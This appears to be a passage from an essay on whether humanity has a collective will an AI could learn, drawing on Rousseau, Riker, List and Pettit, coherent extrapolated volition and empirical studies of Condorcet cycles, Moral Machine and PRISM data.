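The shared-truth assumption is sometimes clearly right. Procaccia and colleagues began their work after talking to the inventors of EteRNA, an online game in which thousands of players design RNA molecules that are meant to fold into stable shapes. A laboratory can make only a few of the designs, so the players vote on which to try. Whether a design folds properly doesn't depend on what the players think. The choice of voting rule is therefore an empirical question in this case, because anyone could use the laboratory's results to measure how accurate the votes are, compare noise models, and choose the rule that finds good designs most often.

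The assumption can also be reasonable for decisions, if people share an aim. Suppose a village wants to build a flood wall where it will prevent the most damage, and people disagree about the site. Their votes are evidence about which site that is, and villagers who voted for the wrong one would be glad to learn of their mistake. But if one site protects the farms and the other protects the harbour, the farmers and the fishermen could remain as divided as before even if an engineer predicted the damage to each exactly.

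Many real disputes combine the two. Ge and colleagues accept maximum-likelihood estimation when people are trying to perceive a common truth, but argue that people can legitimately differ about how an AI should behave because they have different values or priorities. In a single set of training comparisons, people may judge which of two answers gives the right date for a battle and which of two answers about euthanasia is better. Averaging over errors makes sense for the date. On euthanasia, an AI could correct false beliefs about how the laws work, as it could correct the duellists' odds, but any remaining disagreement would not be noise around a shared answer unless there is a moral truth that people perceive imperfectly.

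If there is such a truth, votes might be evidence about it, but it would be a truth about what is right. It would describe what humanity wants only if people wanted to do what is right even when that conflicted with their other wishes. EteRNA doesn't face this difficulty because its players' votes are evidence about which molecules are stable, and the players had accepted the aim of finding a stable one before anyone voted.

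## Philosophical arguments over whether a people has a will

The EteRNA players' votes were evidence of whether a molecule is stable because its stability doesn't depend on what anyone thinks. The philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau's "general will" is the best-known candidate for such a fact in politics.

### Rousseau and the common interest

In *The Social Contract* (1762), Rousseau distinguished the general will from the will of all. The will of all adds up what citizens want for themselves, while the general will concerns only the common interest. Rousseau thought the general will was always right but that citizens could be deceived about what it required. *The will of all*, a University of Waterloo lecture on Rousseau's book, treats the general will as a matter of fact that most people may not know.

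Rousseau also suggested deriving the general will from people's individual wills by taking away "the pluses and minuses that cancel one another" (*Whether the General Will Is Fallible*, Standard Ebooks translation). Suppose a hundred villagers are considering a new road, and each values it at 2 as a member of the village. Fifty own land that would benefit, which adds 5 and makes their wills 7. The other fifty own land that would suffer, which subtracts 5 and makes their wills −3. The total is 350 − 150 = 200, or 2 each, because the private interests cancel out.

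But the same wills could have come from a road that is bad for the village. If the common interest is −1 per person and the private interests are 8 and −2, the villagers' wills are still 7 and −3. An AI that predicted every villager's will exactly could not tell the two cases apart. (Adding the numbers also assumes a common scale, which the section on strength of preference found hard to justify.)

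Rousseau knew that private interests might not cancel out. He wanted citizens to be well informed and to make up their own minds without communicating, because factions would replace many small differences with a few large ones. If there had to be factions, he wanted as many as possible, of equal size. These conditions resemble Condorcet's assumption that voters' errors are independent, and they help only if a common interest already exists that citizens can be mistaken about. If the common interest is just whatever remains after private interests are added together, Rousseau's method is another aggregation rule.

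Denis Diderot claimed in the *Encyclopédie* that all of humanity has a general will, which can be found in the laws of civilised nations, the customs of other peoples, the tacit agreements between enemies of mankind, and the feelings of indignation and resentment. An AI could study all of these. But in an early draft of *The Social Contract*, Rousseau replied that "the human race" is only a collective term that implies no real union among the people it covers. He thought a general will requires people to have formed a political body, so shared feelings would not be enough.

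### Buchanan's objection to group rationality

The economist James Buchanan thought it was a mistake to look for a collective objective. In *Social Choice, Democracy, and Free Markets* (1954), he responded to Arrow's demand that a collective ranking be consistent. He argued that calling a group's ranking rational or irrational treats the group as an organism with ends of its own. We should judge the rationality of such an organism, if it exists, by its own values and not by those of its members. But if only individuals have ends, it makes no sense to ask whether the group is rational. A majority cycle would then be no more of a defect than ordinary disagreement between people.

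Buchanan believed that voting and markets both rest on an individualism that "presumes no social utility", as quoted in *Quotation of the Day…* (DBx, 2017), an economist's post on the blog Cafe Hayek. According to Essential Scholars (2023), he held that a group has no welfare beyond that of its members. In 1962 he and Gordon Tullock again treated the individual as the only real decision-maker, in a chapter available on Econlib as *Individual Rationality in Social Choice*. He even saw an advantage in voting cycles, because a majority that keeps changing cannot permanently exploit the same minority.

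One reply is that Arrow's argument does not require a group mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), he regarded his conditions as value judgments about what a procedure should do. In 1963 he said consistency was desirable because it prevents the final choice from depending on the path taken to reach it. When Ines, Jamal and Katya voted on their projects two at a time, whoever set the order of the votes picked the winner. That is a reason to object to the procedure whether or not the three form an organism.

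Denis (2017), in *The Austrians and the Arrow Impossibility Theorem*, is harsher and finds Buchanan's critique full of misunderstandings. Denis points out that Arrow explicitly applied his theorem to both markets and planning, whereas some economists who follow Buchanan hold that it undermines only planning. This matters to anyone who hopes an AI could infer humanity's objective from prices. Dowding (2006), in *Can Populism Be Defended?*, notes that a person who buys beer instead of champagne has shown only that they prefer beer given their budget. Prices therefore reflect how much money people have as well as what they want.

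Buchanan was right that a collective objective can't be independent of people's ends, but there can still be facts about groups. A group's average age is a fact about its members' ages, and a collective ranking might be a fact about individuals in the same way. DBx takes Arrow to have proved that there is no will of the people, but the theorem does not establish that, as explained in the section on rankings. It leaves open which function of people's preferences, if any, counts as their collective will.

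### Riker's two arguments

William Riker's *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982) is the best-known attempt to show that no people has a will. He described populism as the view that what the people want as a body should be policy, and that people are free when their wishes are law. He argued that this view fails "merely because it is empty" (quoted in Ingham 2013, *Social choice theory, populism, and popular control*).

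One of his arguments is that aggregation can be incoherent. Suppose respecting the popular will means never adopting a policy when a large majority thinks an available alternative is much better. If such majorities form a cycle, every policy breaks this requirement.

Cycles are especially hard to avoid when people divide something up. Suppose that Ines, Jamal and Katya can split their fund, and each cares only about how much goes to their favourite project, which is A for Ines, B for Jamal and C for Katya. An equal split loses to one that gives half to A and half to B, which Ines and Jamal prefer. That loses to 60% for B and 40% for C, which loses to 10% for A and 90% for C. Every division loses to some other division, because it gives somebody a share that the other two could divide between themselves.

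Ingham explains that this is typical. When options differ along a single line, single-peaked preferences guarantee a Condorcet winner. When options differ in two or more respects and people prefer compromises to extremes, there is almost never a Condorcet winner, and a tiny change in people's preferences can remove any that exists. The political theorist Gerry Mackie replied to Riker that cycles are rare in real politics. Ingham thinks Mackie partly confuses cycles in majority preferences with governments actually cycling from one policy to another. A policy may stay in place for decades even though a majority would always have preferred something else.

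Riker's other argument is that different rules give different results from the same preferences. He imagined an observer, Zeus, who knows every voter's true tastes. *Empirical social choice* (Kurrild-Klitgaard, 2014) quotes him as saying that even Zeus could not predict the social choice without also knowing the method of aggregation. One of Riker's examples was a group of scientists who ranked possible spacecraft trajectories. Two voting procedures picked one set of trajectories, two others picked another, and plurality voting would have picked a third.

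An AI with a perfect world model would be in Zeus's position. This argument doesn't depend on a cycle, so it holds even if Mackie is right. But it doesn't apply where all reasonable rules agree, as they do about burning the money, so it better supports the view that the popular will is incomplete than the view that it is empty.

### Voting as evidence about the common good

In 1986, two articles in the journal *Ethics* offered a different reply to Riker. One of them, Joshua Cohen's *An Epistemic Conception of Democracy*, described a form of populism. In this view, the standard of correct decisions, such as the common good, does not depend on how people vote. Votes express beliefs about what meets that standard rather than personal preferences, and people adjust their beliefs partly in response to what others believe. Rousseau similarly wrote that a citizen who loses a vote learns that he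 was mistaken about the general will.

Jules Coleman and John Ferejohn, in *Democracy and Social Choice*, argued that on this view Riker should have asked how reliably a voting rule produces the right answer. If two thermometers give different readings, at least one is inaccurate, but there is still a temperature. Likewise, if two voting rules select different policies as serving the common good, one may simply be wrong.

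Dowding agrees that Riker does not argue against this version. Riker introduces the general will as the "objectively correct common interest" but quickly turns to voters who express preferences, and all his arguments are about them.

The reply defends the idea of a common good against Riker, but it gives no reason to believe that one exists on any particular question. A thermometer is useful because we can check temperatures in other ways. The reply also applies only to votes that express beliefs, so an AI would have to separate those from votes that express what the voter wants, like Katya's for C. Even if it succeeded, people who vote sincerely for the common good may mean different things by it, such as the greatest total benefit or the best deal for the worst-off.

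### What Riker does and does not establish

Dowding also divides preference-based populism into strong and weak versions. A strong populist claims that there is one correct representation of people's preferences. A weak populist claims only that once a society has adopted a reasonable rule, the rule's result counts as the popular will. Dowding thinks Riker's case against strong populism is sound, and he explains why with an example adapted from Mackie.

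Five members of a business school and four theologians are going to a reception that will serve only one drink. The business school likes beer best. The theologians don't drink alcohol and want coffee. At first the list of options contains beer, coffee and four other non-alcoholic drinks. The organiser then adds wine, gin, whisky and vodka, which the business school ranks just below beer and the theologians rank below everything else.

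| Drinks on the list | Majority vote, beer against coffee | Borda count |
|---|---|---|
| Six | Beer, 5 to 4 | Coffee, 40 to 25 |
| Ten | Beer, 5 to 4 | Beer, 61 to 56 |

Many people will feel that the reception should serve coffee, because otherwise the four theologians will have nothing to drink. This is a judgment about which wishes deserve protection, and liberals often protect such wishes with special rights instead of leaving them to a vote. People will feel the same whichever list the organiser uses, so they can't be relying on the Borda count to tell them what the group wants. Strength of feeling doesn't explain the judgment either. Dowding suggests that we would still side with the theologians if the other five guests were alcoholics who craved a drink more than the theologians disliked going without.

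Riker argued against weak populism that people can manipulate every voting rule, by voting insincerely or by controlling the agenda, so we can never be sure that a result reflects what they really want. Mackie objected that doubt about some results does not justify doubt about all of them. Dowding partly defends Riker, on the grounds that ballots list only a few of the possible options and people consider who can win when they vote. An AI that knew everyone's true rankings would avoid this difficulty, as it would the one raised by the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem. Even then, if a result counts as the popular will only because a society chose the rule, it is a fact about that society's decision.

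### Control without a popular will

Riker concluded that democracy should aim only to let voters remove bad officials through elections, with no need to claim that officials carry out what the people want. Ingham argues that Riker has the implications backwards.

He imagines a country in which anyone may run for office but only members of a privileged class do. These candidates share a view of good policy that everyone else rejects, and they don't mind losing. Voters can remove an official, but only by electing another who will do the same. The country meets Riker's minimal standard, yet its voters have no control over policy. We can explain what has gone wrong only by saying that policy fails to respond to what the citizens want. When citizens disagree, describing what they collectively want requires some rule for combining their preferences, which Riker wanted to do without.

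Direct democracy doesn't face the same difficulty, because citizens who vote on laws control them through their actions. Ingham compares these citizens to a taxi driver. A driver with inconsistent preferences may go round in circles but still controls the taxi. A passenger controls the route only if the driver goes where the passenger wants, so a passenger without coherent wishes can't control it. Ingham suggests that the idea of a popular will may be most useful to people who defend rule by an elite, since they need it to explain how the elite serves everyone else.

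If an AI made decisions for humanity, as a driver does for a passenger, its developers might claim that people remained in control because the AI did what humanity wanted. They would then need to explain what humanity wants when people disagree. People who could still vote on the AI's plans or stop it would have a form of control that doesn't depend on that explanation. They might use this control badly, and Ingham admits that citizens in direct control may still pass laws that most of them dislike.

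### Three judges and the theory of group agents

Ingham finds an older version of the procedural view in Thomas Hobbes. Hobbes held that the will of the people in a democracy is whatever their assembly declares by majority vote, and that outside the assembly the same citizens are a crowd with no will. Christian List and Philip Pettit have developed a modern theory of how organisation can give a group a mind of its own.

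One argument starts from a problem about courts that the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described. Three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breaking a contract. He is liable if and only if he had a binding contract (p) and failed to do what it required (q).

| | p | q | p and q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
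| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority of judges can accept p, accept q and reject "p and q", even when each judge is consistent. In 2002 List and Pettit proved that no procedure, majority voting or otherwise, can handle every combination of consistent individual judgments, treat all judges alike, treat all propositions alike, and always produce a complete and consistent set of collective judgments.

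Courts reach verdicts in such cases by giving up one of these requirements. If the judges vote on p and q separately and draw the conclusion from the results, the defendant is liable, although only one judge thinks so. If they vote directly on liability, he is not liable, and the verdict conflicts with what most of them think about p and q. An AI that knew all nine judgments would still have to know the court's procedure to work out the verdict.

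In *Group Agency* (2011), List and Pettit argue that a group is an agent when it forms something like beliefs and goals, keeps them reasonably consistent and acts on them. For example, a company's members may notice that a new proposal conflicts with last year's plan and decide which to give up. The company's attitudes depend entirely on what its members think and do and how they are organised, but its view on a question need not match the majority's. This answers Buchanan's dilemma, because the group has no existence apart from individuals, yet it still makes sense to ask whether its decisions are consistent.

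On this account, a group's objective can be an ordinary fact, but a limited one. The court's verdict depends on a procedure that somebody chose, and a company may aim to raise its profits even if few of its employees care about that. Finding out what an organisation is trying to do therefore doesn't establish what its members want.

### Whether humanity is organised enough

Humanity has no assembly that decides on its behalf. In the United Nations General Assembly, Tuvalu, with about ten thousand people, has the same vote as India, with more than 1.4 billion. Most of the Assembly's resolutions are only recommendations. The Security Council can bind states, but any of its five permanent members can veto a substantive decision. Neither body has a procedure for making a general ranking of humanity's possible futures.

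The best evidence for collective objectives at this scale comes from narrower projects. In 1959 the World Health Assembly, in which nearly every government now has a vote, adopted the goal of eradicating smallpox. Progress was slow, so in 1967 the World Health Organization began a more intensive campaign, which came to rely less on mass vaccination and more on finding and containing outbreaks. The Assembly declared the disease eradicated in 1980. An institution had formed a goal, revised its methods and acted, much as List and Pettit require. An AI could have inferred the goal from the organisation's records.

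One could call that humanity's objective, though strictly it belonged to an organisation of governments, some of which didn't represent their people. It was also an easy case, because hardly anyone wanted smallpox to persist. No comparable institution decides most of the hard questions about what a powerful AI should do. If List and Pettit are right, humanity could form an objective on these questions by building such an institution, but an AI can't infer the decisions of an institution that doesn't exist.

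### Convergence in coherent extrapolated volition

People who are not organised might still agree. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, proposed that a powerful AI should work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and had grown closer together. It should act where these extrapolated wishes cohere and not act where they conflict. The proposal leaves the AI to find out whether people's wishes cohere, and on which subjects, so it doesn't assume that humanity has a collective objective.

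The more people agree, the less the choice of voting rule matters. If 99% of people would rank the same option first, that option wins under plurality voting and instant runoff, and it is the Condorcet winner. It also wins the Borda count if there are fewer than a hundred options.

Below that level, coherence needs a definition. Yudkowsky did not want a simple majority vote, and wrote that a strong, clear wish held by 10% of humanity might counter a weak, muddled one held by 60%. He also wanted it to be easier for people's wishes to prevent something than to bring it about. Both ideas are sensible, but they are parts of an aggregation rule. The first requires comparing the strength of different people's wishes, and the second deliberately breaks May's neutrality condition by favouring inaction. The AI could discover how far people agree, but somebody would first have to decide how much agreement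 is enough.

In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, Joel Leibo and colleagues (2025) object to what they call the axiom of rational convergence, the assumption that people would agree on values if they had enough time, information and discussion. They see lasting disagreement as normal in human societies. In their view, people have managed to live together by developing conventions and institutions that suit particular communities and settings, without first settling what is right. They would have AI follow the norms appropriate to each setting and treat disagreement as something to manage.

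Their history shows that peace doesn't require moral agreement. It's weaker evidence about what people would want under Yudkowsky's conditions, which no society has met. A defender can reply that many past disagreements, such as those about witchcraft, rested on false beliefs that better information removed. But more information may not remove disagreements like the one between Broome and the financial adviser, which might even sharpen if people understood their own values better. No one yet knows how much people would agree under those conditions. Under Yudkowsky's proposal, the AI would act only where they agree, so if supporters have overestimated that agreement, it would do less than they hoped.

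### The moral realist's reply

Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks or wants. They can accept everything that Riker and Leibo and colleagues say about conflicting preferences and still hold that a well-designed AI should find out what is right, rather than aggregate preferences. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom discussed an AI designed to do whatever is morally right, which would use its greater intelligence to work out what that is.

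Such a view explains why popular support isn't enough to make a policy just. Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, gives the example of a discriminatory policy that could be unjust despite strong public support. He concludes that preferences are evidence for how an AI should behave but "not its final standard". Neuman does not argue for moral realism, and he thinks people need some procedure for judging preferences and settling conflicts. A realist would add that the procedure can get the answer wrong.

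If moral realism is true, moral facts might even determine which aggregation rule is correct. For example, if utilitarianism is the correct moral theory, then maximin is the wrong rule, though no one could learn this from people's preferences alone.

An AI would have difficulty finding this out. Moral theories may face the problem from the first section, that we cannot use data to choose between two theories that make the same predictions. In 1977 the philosopher Gilbert Harman argued that when someone sees children setting fire to a cat and judges it wrong, the person's psychology and upbringing are enough to explain the judgment. In his view, also assuming that the act really was wrong lets us predict nothing further. Nicholas Sturgeon replied that people do use moral facts in explanations, for example when they explain Hitler's actions by his depravity. A defender of Harman can answer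 that a full description of Hitler's beliefs and desires would predict the same actions.

Some moral realists instead argue that people's moral beliefs would converge. Derek Parfit claimed in *On What Matters* (2011) that people who knew all the relevant facts, reflected carefully on the arguments and were free of distorting influences would have similar moral beliefs. He admitted that deep disagreement under those conditions would cast doubt on people's ability to recognise moral truths. His realism therefore depends on a kind of convergence too, but of beliefs about what is right rather than of wishes.

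Proving moral realism would not show that humanity has a collective will. Bostrom pointed out that an AI doing what is morally right might not give people what they want. Morality could, for example, require the rich to give away nearly everything they own even if hardly anyone wanted that. One could call this humanity's proper objective, but an AI could not describe it as what humanity wants.

### Authority from deliberation

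In *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, which discusses who should set the goals of scientific research, Heidari and Mohseni (2026) argue that even if an AI could predict what people would decide after a full and fair discussion, the prediction would not replace the discussion. They grant that an AI might understand human values perfectly, but respond that values "are not fixed facts waiting to be discovered". A community forms its values partly by deliberating. Even if an AI could forecast an election with certainty, announcing the winner would not replace the election, because the result gets its authority from citizens deliberating and voting.

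The claim about authority is more convincing than the claim about discovery. If an AI can predict what a community will come to value, there is a fact about what those values will be, even though the community doesn't hold them yet. But even a correct election forecast can't replace the votes that give the winner the right to take office. Likewise, a doctor who is certain that a patient would agree to an operation should normally still ask.

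An obvious objection is that deliberation is slow and that powerful groups can capture it. Heidari and Mohseni accept this and would reserve full deliberation for important decisions. They welcome AI systems that combine people's preferences and propose research agendas, provided that people set the standards for judging the proposals, adopt them for reasons they can state, keep real power to reject them, and make any overrides openly.

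This gives people a reason to decide for themselves even when the AI would have got the answer right, but it doesn't give them a rule for deciding. If the hundred people from the first section talked for a year and kept the same rankings, they would still have to choose a rule. The result would have an authority that the AI's correct predictions lacked, because they would have agreed to the rule and voted. If they could not agree on a rule either, discussion alone would not have given them a collective objective.

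## Observed agreement in elections and surveys

The hundred people and the 55 ballots are invented cases, so they show only what can happen. Kurrild-Klitgaard explains that Riker believed cycles are almost universal in real politics and usually go unnoticed. If Riker was wrong, and the common rules rarely disagree when applied to real preferences, people would seldom have to argue about which rule to use.

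### Cycles among random rankings

Theorists first estimated the frequency of cycles by assuming that every ranking is equally likely and that each person's ranking is independent of everyone else's. They call this an impartial culture. With three people and three options, majorities form a cycle in 12 of the 216 possible profiles: those where the three people hold Ines's, Jamal's and Katya's rankings in some order, or the reverses of those rankings. That is 5.6%. As the number of voters grows, the probability rises towards

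1/4 − (3/2π) arcsin(1/3) ≈ 8.8%.

A Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other in head-to-head majority votes, becomes less likely as the number of options grows. In simulations with 25 voters, there was no Condorcet winner 8% of the time with three options, 24% with five and 48% with ten.

Larger electorates don't make cycles less likely in an impartial culture, because every head-to-head contest is a toss-up however many people vote. If 51% of a population prefers A to B, 51% prefers B to C and 51% prefers A to C, a small group drawn from it could still produce a cycle by chance, but a group of millions almost never would. In a common model that places voters and candidates in a space of political positions, three candidates form a cycle 5% of the time with 100 voters and 0.06% of the time with 10,000.

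Mackie (2009) writes in *The Reception of Social Choice Theory by Democratic Theory* that the slightest departure from an impartial culture makes cycles rarer as the electorate grows. This is too strong, because if a population leaned equally towards the rankings of Ines, Jamal and Katya, a larger electorate would make a cycle more likely. We need evidence to know which way real populations lean.

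### Counts from ballots and surveys

In 2014 the social choice theorist Van Deemen reviewed the published studies, which covered 265 elections, 25 of which (9.4%) had cycles. That figure is probably too high, because researchers are more likely to write about an election that has a cycle. Van Deemen concluded that the practical importance of cycles was still unsettled. *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox* (Barbaro and Kurella, 2025) attributes the uncertainty largely to a lack of reliable data.

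Two recent projects avoid the selection problem by checking every election in a large collection. *BallotRank* (Todd and Volić, 2026) used ranked ballots from public elections and a free online polling service. Barbaro and Kurella used surveys taken after national elections in 59 countries, in which 424,413 people rated up to nine parties or candidates from 0 to 10. They turned each person's ratings into a ranking and compared the options two at a time.

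| Data | Source | Elections | No Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, ranked ballots | Todd and Volić | 538 | 2 |
| Scottish councils, ranked ballots | Todd and Volić | 1,070 | 14 |
| Australian states and mayors, ranked ballots | Todd and Volić | 328 | 0 |
| National elections, surveys | Barbaro and Kurella | 253 | 1 |
| Online polls | Todd and Volić | 22,309 | 5,884 |

The only cycle in the national surveys was in Peru's 2011 presidential election, and it disappeared when Barbaro and Kurella corrected for groups of voters that the survey had under-represented. They also redrew each sample 10,000 times to check whether they had missed a cycle by chance. In 198 of the 212 parliamentary elections, none of the redrawn samples contained a cycle.

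The online polls look very different, mostly because they are small. Those with a Condorcet winner averaged 33 ballots and nine options. Ties are common in such small groups, and a tie, like a cycle, can leave a poll without a Condorcet winner. An earlier count by Andrew Myers, who runs the service, found cycles in 17% of polls with at least 10 votes but in 1.2% of those with at least 300.

These results agree with older work by the psychologist Michel Regenwetter, who argued for studying preference distributions drawn from surveys instead of theoretical ones. In *Behavioral Social Choice* (2006), he and three colleagues found almost no sign of cycles in election surveys from the United States, Germany and France. They thought an unrepresentative sample of voters or parliament was a more serious danger than cycles.

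Exceptions occur even in large electorates. Kurrild-Klitgaard (2001), in *An Empirical Example of the Condorcet Paradox of Voting*, found a cycle in a poll about whom Danes wanted as prime minister. Opinion polls also suggest that Romania's 2009 presidential election had at least one cycle. The winner, Băsescu, would probably have lost head-to-head contests against two candidates who never reached the runoff.

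### The Minneapolis cycle

The 2021 election for the Ward 2 seat on the Minneapolis city council was one of the two American elections without a Condorcet winner, a candidate who beats every other candidate head to head. In the ballots tabulated by Graham-Squire and McCune (2023) in *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022*, Yusra Arab beat Cam Gordon by 225 votes, Gordon beat Robin Wonsley Worlobah by 73, and Worlobah beat Arab by 19.

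Worlobah won the instant runoff, but Arab would have won a Borda count. Minimax, a rule designed for cycles, elects the candidate whose worst defeat is smallest, but here the winner depends on how we measure a defeat. Arab wins if we measure it by margin, because she lost to Worlobah by only 19 votes. Worlobah wins if we measure it by how many people preferred the opponent, because 3,708 people preferred Gordon to Worlobah, while 4,056 preferred Worlobah to Arab.

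The ballot may have helped create the cycle. Voters could rank only three of the five candidates, and *Ranked Choice Bedlam in a 2022 Oakland School Director Election* (2023) notes that the cycle might have vanished if they could have ranked all five. The Oakland election, the other American case, was also close, with a margin of 46 votes in its narrowest contest. In both elections, there would have been a Condorcet winner if a few dozen voters had changed their minds.

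### How often rules choose the same winner

Voting rules can disagree even without a cycle, so counting cycles underestimates how often the choice of rule matters. Barbaro and Kurella found that 93.4% of Borda count winners were also Condorcet winners, meaning they beat every other candidate head-to-head. Graham-Squire and McCune found an even higher rate for instant runoff in 182 American elections where no candidate had a majority of first choices. All but one of these elections had a Condorcet winner, and instant runoff elected that candidate in 179 of the 181.

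Approval voting, in which people mark every candidate they find acceptable, also seems to agree with the other rules. Regenwetter and Bernard Grofman reconstructed possible rankings from seven such elections in *Approval Voting, Borda Winners, and Condorcet Winners* (1998). Approval voting always chose the Borda winner, and the evidence strongly suggested that it also chose the Condorcet winner when there was one.

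Counting only first choices gives different results much more often. In Barbaro and Kurella's data, the Condorcet winner received the most votes in 61% of parliamentary elections under proportional representation, 68% under plurality voting and 82% under mixed systems, and in 79% of presidential elections. In 2010, the Dutch party D66 was the Condorcet winner but received only 7% of the vote. Some of these mismatches may come from tactical voting, since the study compares real votes with preferences reported in surveys.

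The two American elections in which instant runoff did not elect the Condorcet winner show how this happens. Each column below uses the ballots for the last three candidates.

| Rule | Burlington mayor, 2009 | Alaska special election, August 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Most first choices | Wright | Peltola |
| Instant runoff | Kiss | Peltola |
| Head-to-head majorities | Montroll | Begich |
| Borda count | Montroll | Begich |

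Mary Peltola, a Democrat, ran against two Republicans, Nick Begich and Sarah Palin, for Alaska's only seat in the US House of Representatives. Begich had the fewest first choices, 53,810, so he was eliminated first, and Peltola then beat Palin by 91,277 to 86,044. But many voters on both sides ranked Begich second. In head-to-head counts of the same ballots, he beats Palin by about 101,200 to 63,600 and Peltola by about 87,900 to 79,400, so he would have won if Palin had not run. (Graham-Squire and McCune's text gives him 93,052 votes against Peltola, which doesn't match their table.)

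### Mackie's argument from correlation

In *Is Democracy Impossible?*, Mackie objects that Riker's examples show only a logical possibility. He argues that real people's rankings are at least mildly correlated, so reasonable voting rules tend to give the same result. He attributes the correlation to people living in the same world and having the same basic nature, and he expects it to be strongest on matters of common concern, such as peace, prosperity and basic rights.

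A small correlation between voters' rankings can be enough for different voting rules to pick the same winner. Suppose that 99% of a very large population is spread evenly over the six possible rankings of A, B and C, and the other 1% all rank them A, B, C. Then A has 34% of first choices against 33% for each of the others, beats B and C head to head by 50.5% to 49.5%, and wins the Borda count. The evenly spread rankings cancel out, so the 1% decide the result under all three rules.

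In real elections, though, preferences are correlated mainly through ideology, which affects the rules differently. Barbaro and Kurella found that people like parties less the further away they see them on a left-right scale. They use the Dutch election of 2017, the closest three-way contest in their data, to show how this prevents cycles. Among 938 respondents, the centrist D66 beat the conservative VVD by 15, and the VVD beat the left-wing GroenLinks by 8. Reversing both results would have created a cycle. But only respondents who ranked GroenLinks first, the VVD second and D66 last favoured both reversals, and there were just 50 of them, because few people on the left or the right put the centre last.

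The same pattern makes plurality voting disagree with the other rules. A centrist party that hardly anyone ranks last may also be the favourite of very few. D66 received 12% of the vote in 2017 and finished fourth. Mackie's argument is therefore strong against the claim that cycles are common, fairly strong for rules that use whole rankings, and weak for plurality voting. He could reply that plurality voting isn't a reasonable rule. Many theorists would agree, but they would need a reason other than how often it disagrees with the other rules.

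### From a handful of parties to every possible outcome

Elections offer voters a short list of options. Parties have already combined many of their preferences by dropping policies that almost nobody wants and bundling thousands of separate questions into a few programmes. A collective objective for an AI would have to rank an open-ended set of outcomes, most of which no party has proposed.

This difference matters because, as the previous section explained, there is almost never a Condorcet winner when preferences vary in two or more respects and every combination of policies is an option. Barbaro and Kurella found few cycles even though two or three dimensions were enough to describe people's ratings in 83% of their elections. This is probably because voters were choosing among only a few points in the space of policies. There could still be cycles among all the policies the parties might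 have adopted.

Mackie's answer relies on the uncovered set. An option is in this set if, for every other option, it either beats that option by majority vote or beats a third option that does. When many people hold views near the centre, the set is usually a small central region. Majority votes might still cycle within it, but only among similar compromises. Mackie concedes that this answer fails when people are only dividing a fixed sum, because the uncovered set is then about as large as the whole range of divisions that people favour. Some of the hardest questions about powerful AI, such as who should receive the wealth it produces, are partly about dividing a fixed sum.

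Having more options also creates more chances for a cycle. Barbaro and Kurella checked about 8,000 sets of three parties or candidates and found five cycles, a rate of 0.06%. A thousand outcomes contain about 166 million sets of three, so the same rate would give roughly 100,000 cycles. The rate could be much lower for outcomes that differ greatly and much higher for outcomes that people find nearly equal. Many of the cycles would rank far below the best outcome and matter only if the better outcomes were unavailable.

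In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025), Kaizhao Liu and colleagues prove that as the number of possible answers from a language model grows, the probability of a Condorcet cycle among them approaches 1 exponentially fast. A reward model gives each answer a single number, so it cannot reproduce majority preferences that form a cycle.

A rough calculation shows why the probability of a cycle rises so quickly with the number of answers. With 100 answers, 99 can be divided into 33 separate groups of three. If many voters rank the answers at random, each group independently has an 8.8% chance of a cycle, so the chance that none of the 33 groups has one is 0.912³³, or about 5%.

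The theorem's result depends on the impartial culture assumption, under which every ranking of the answers is equally likely. If this assumption held for elections, each party would be equally likely to appear at every place in people's rankings. Barbaro and Kurella tested this prediction and rejected it for 1,422 of 1,429 parties and candidates. People are similarly unlikely to rank a clear answer and a page of gibberish at random, though random ranking better describes how they might treat ten paraphrases of the same sentence. Cycles are therefore probably more common among chatbot answers than among parties, but less common than the theorem implies. Confirming this would require measuring them.

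### Values across countries

Researchers have also asked people around the world more directly what machines should do. The best-known early attempt was the Moral Machine, a website about driverless cars. Visitors saw a car with failed brakes and chose which of two groups it should kill. The groups differed in features such as size, age, sex, fitness, social status and whether they were people or pets. Edmond Awad and colleagues reported on about 40 million of these decisions, from 233 countries and territories, in *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018).

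The three strongest preferences were for saving people over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Their strength varied by country. The preference for the young was much weaker in a group of mostly Asian countries, and the preference for people over pets was weaker in a group that included much of Latin America. People disagreed considerably even where the average preference was strong. The probability of saving young characters was 0.49 higher than that of saving old ones, so roughly a quarter of these choices favored the old.

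The participants chose to visit the site, and many were young men, so they weren't a representative sample of humanity. Some of their apparent preferences also came from the options, which forced them to favour one group. When Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray later let people choose to treat both groups equally, most did so in several comparisons, including the one between men and women.

The PRISM dataset, which Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues published in 2024, contains 8,011 conversations that 1,500 people from 75 countries had with 21 language models. The participants scored the models' answers and wrote, in their own words, how an AI should behave. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) recorded which values each person asked for, rejected or mentioned with mixed feelings in these written instructions.

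Truthfulness was the most popular request, made by 49% of participants. Fewer than a quarter asked for any other single value. Those who didn't mention truthfulness may still value it, because the answers averaged 40 words and people may leave out whatever seems too obvious to mention. The participants were English-speaking online workers, and two people who coded the same answers agreed only moderately about which values the answers contained.

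People meant different things by truthfulness. Some wanted claims with sources, some wanted the opinions of experts, and some wanted the AI to give unpopular views. Suppose someone asks whether a common food is dangerous, and most experts say it isn't but a few studies have found that it is. An answer that reports only the expert consensus would satisfy the second group but might look like a cover-up to the third. Everyone asked for the truth, but a reward model that favours "truthful" answers would have to be based on somebody's idea of what counts as truthful.

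People disagreed openly on other subjects, including whether an AI should behave like a human and whether there should be limits on what it will say. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also found that people often distinguished between what an AI should do by default and what it should do on request. Some disagreements might disappear if the AI followed each user's request, since one person's humorous chatbot needn't bother anyone else. That would not help when people object to what the AI does for others.

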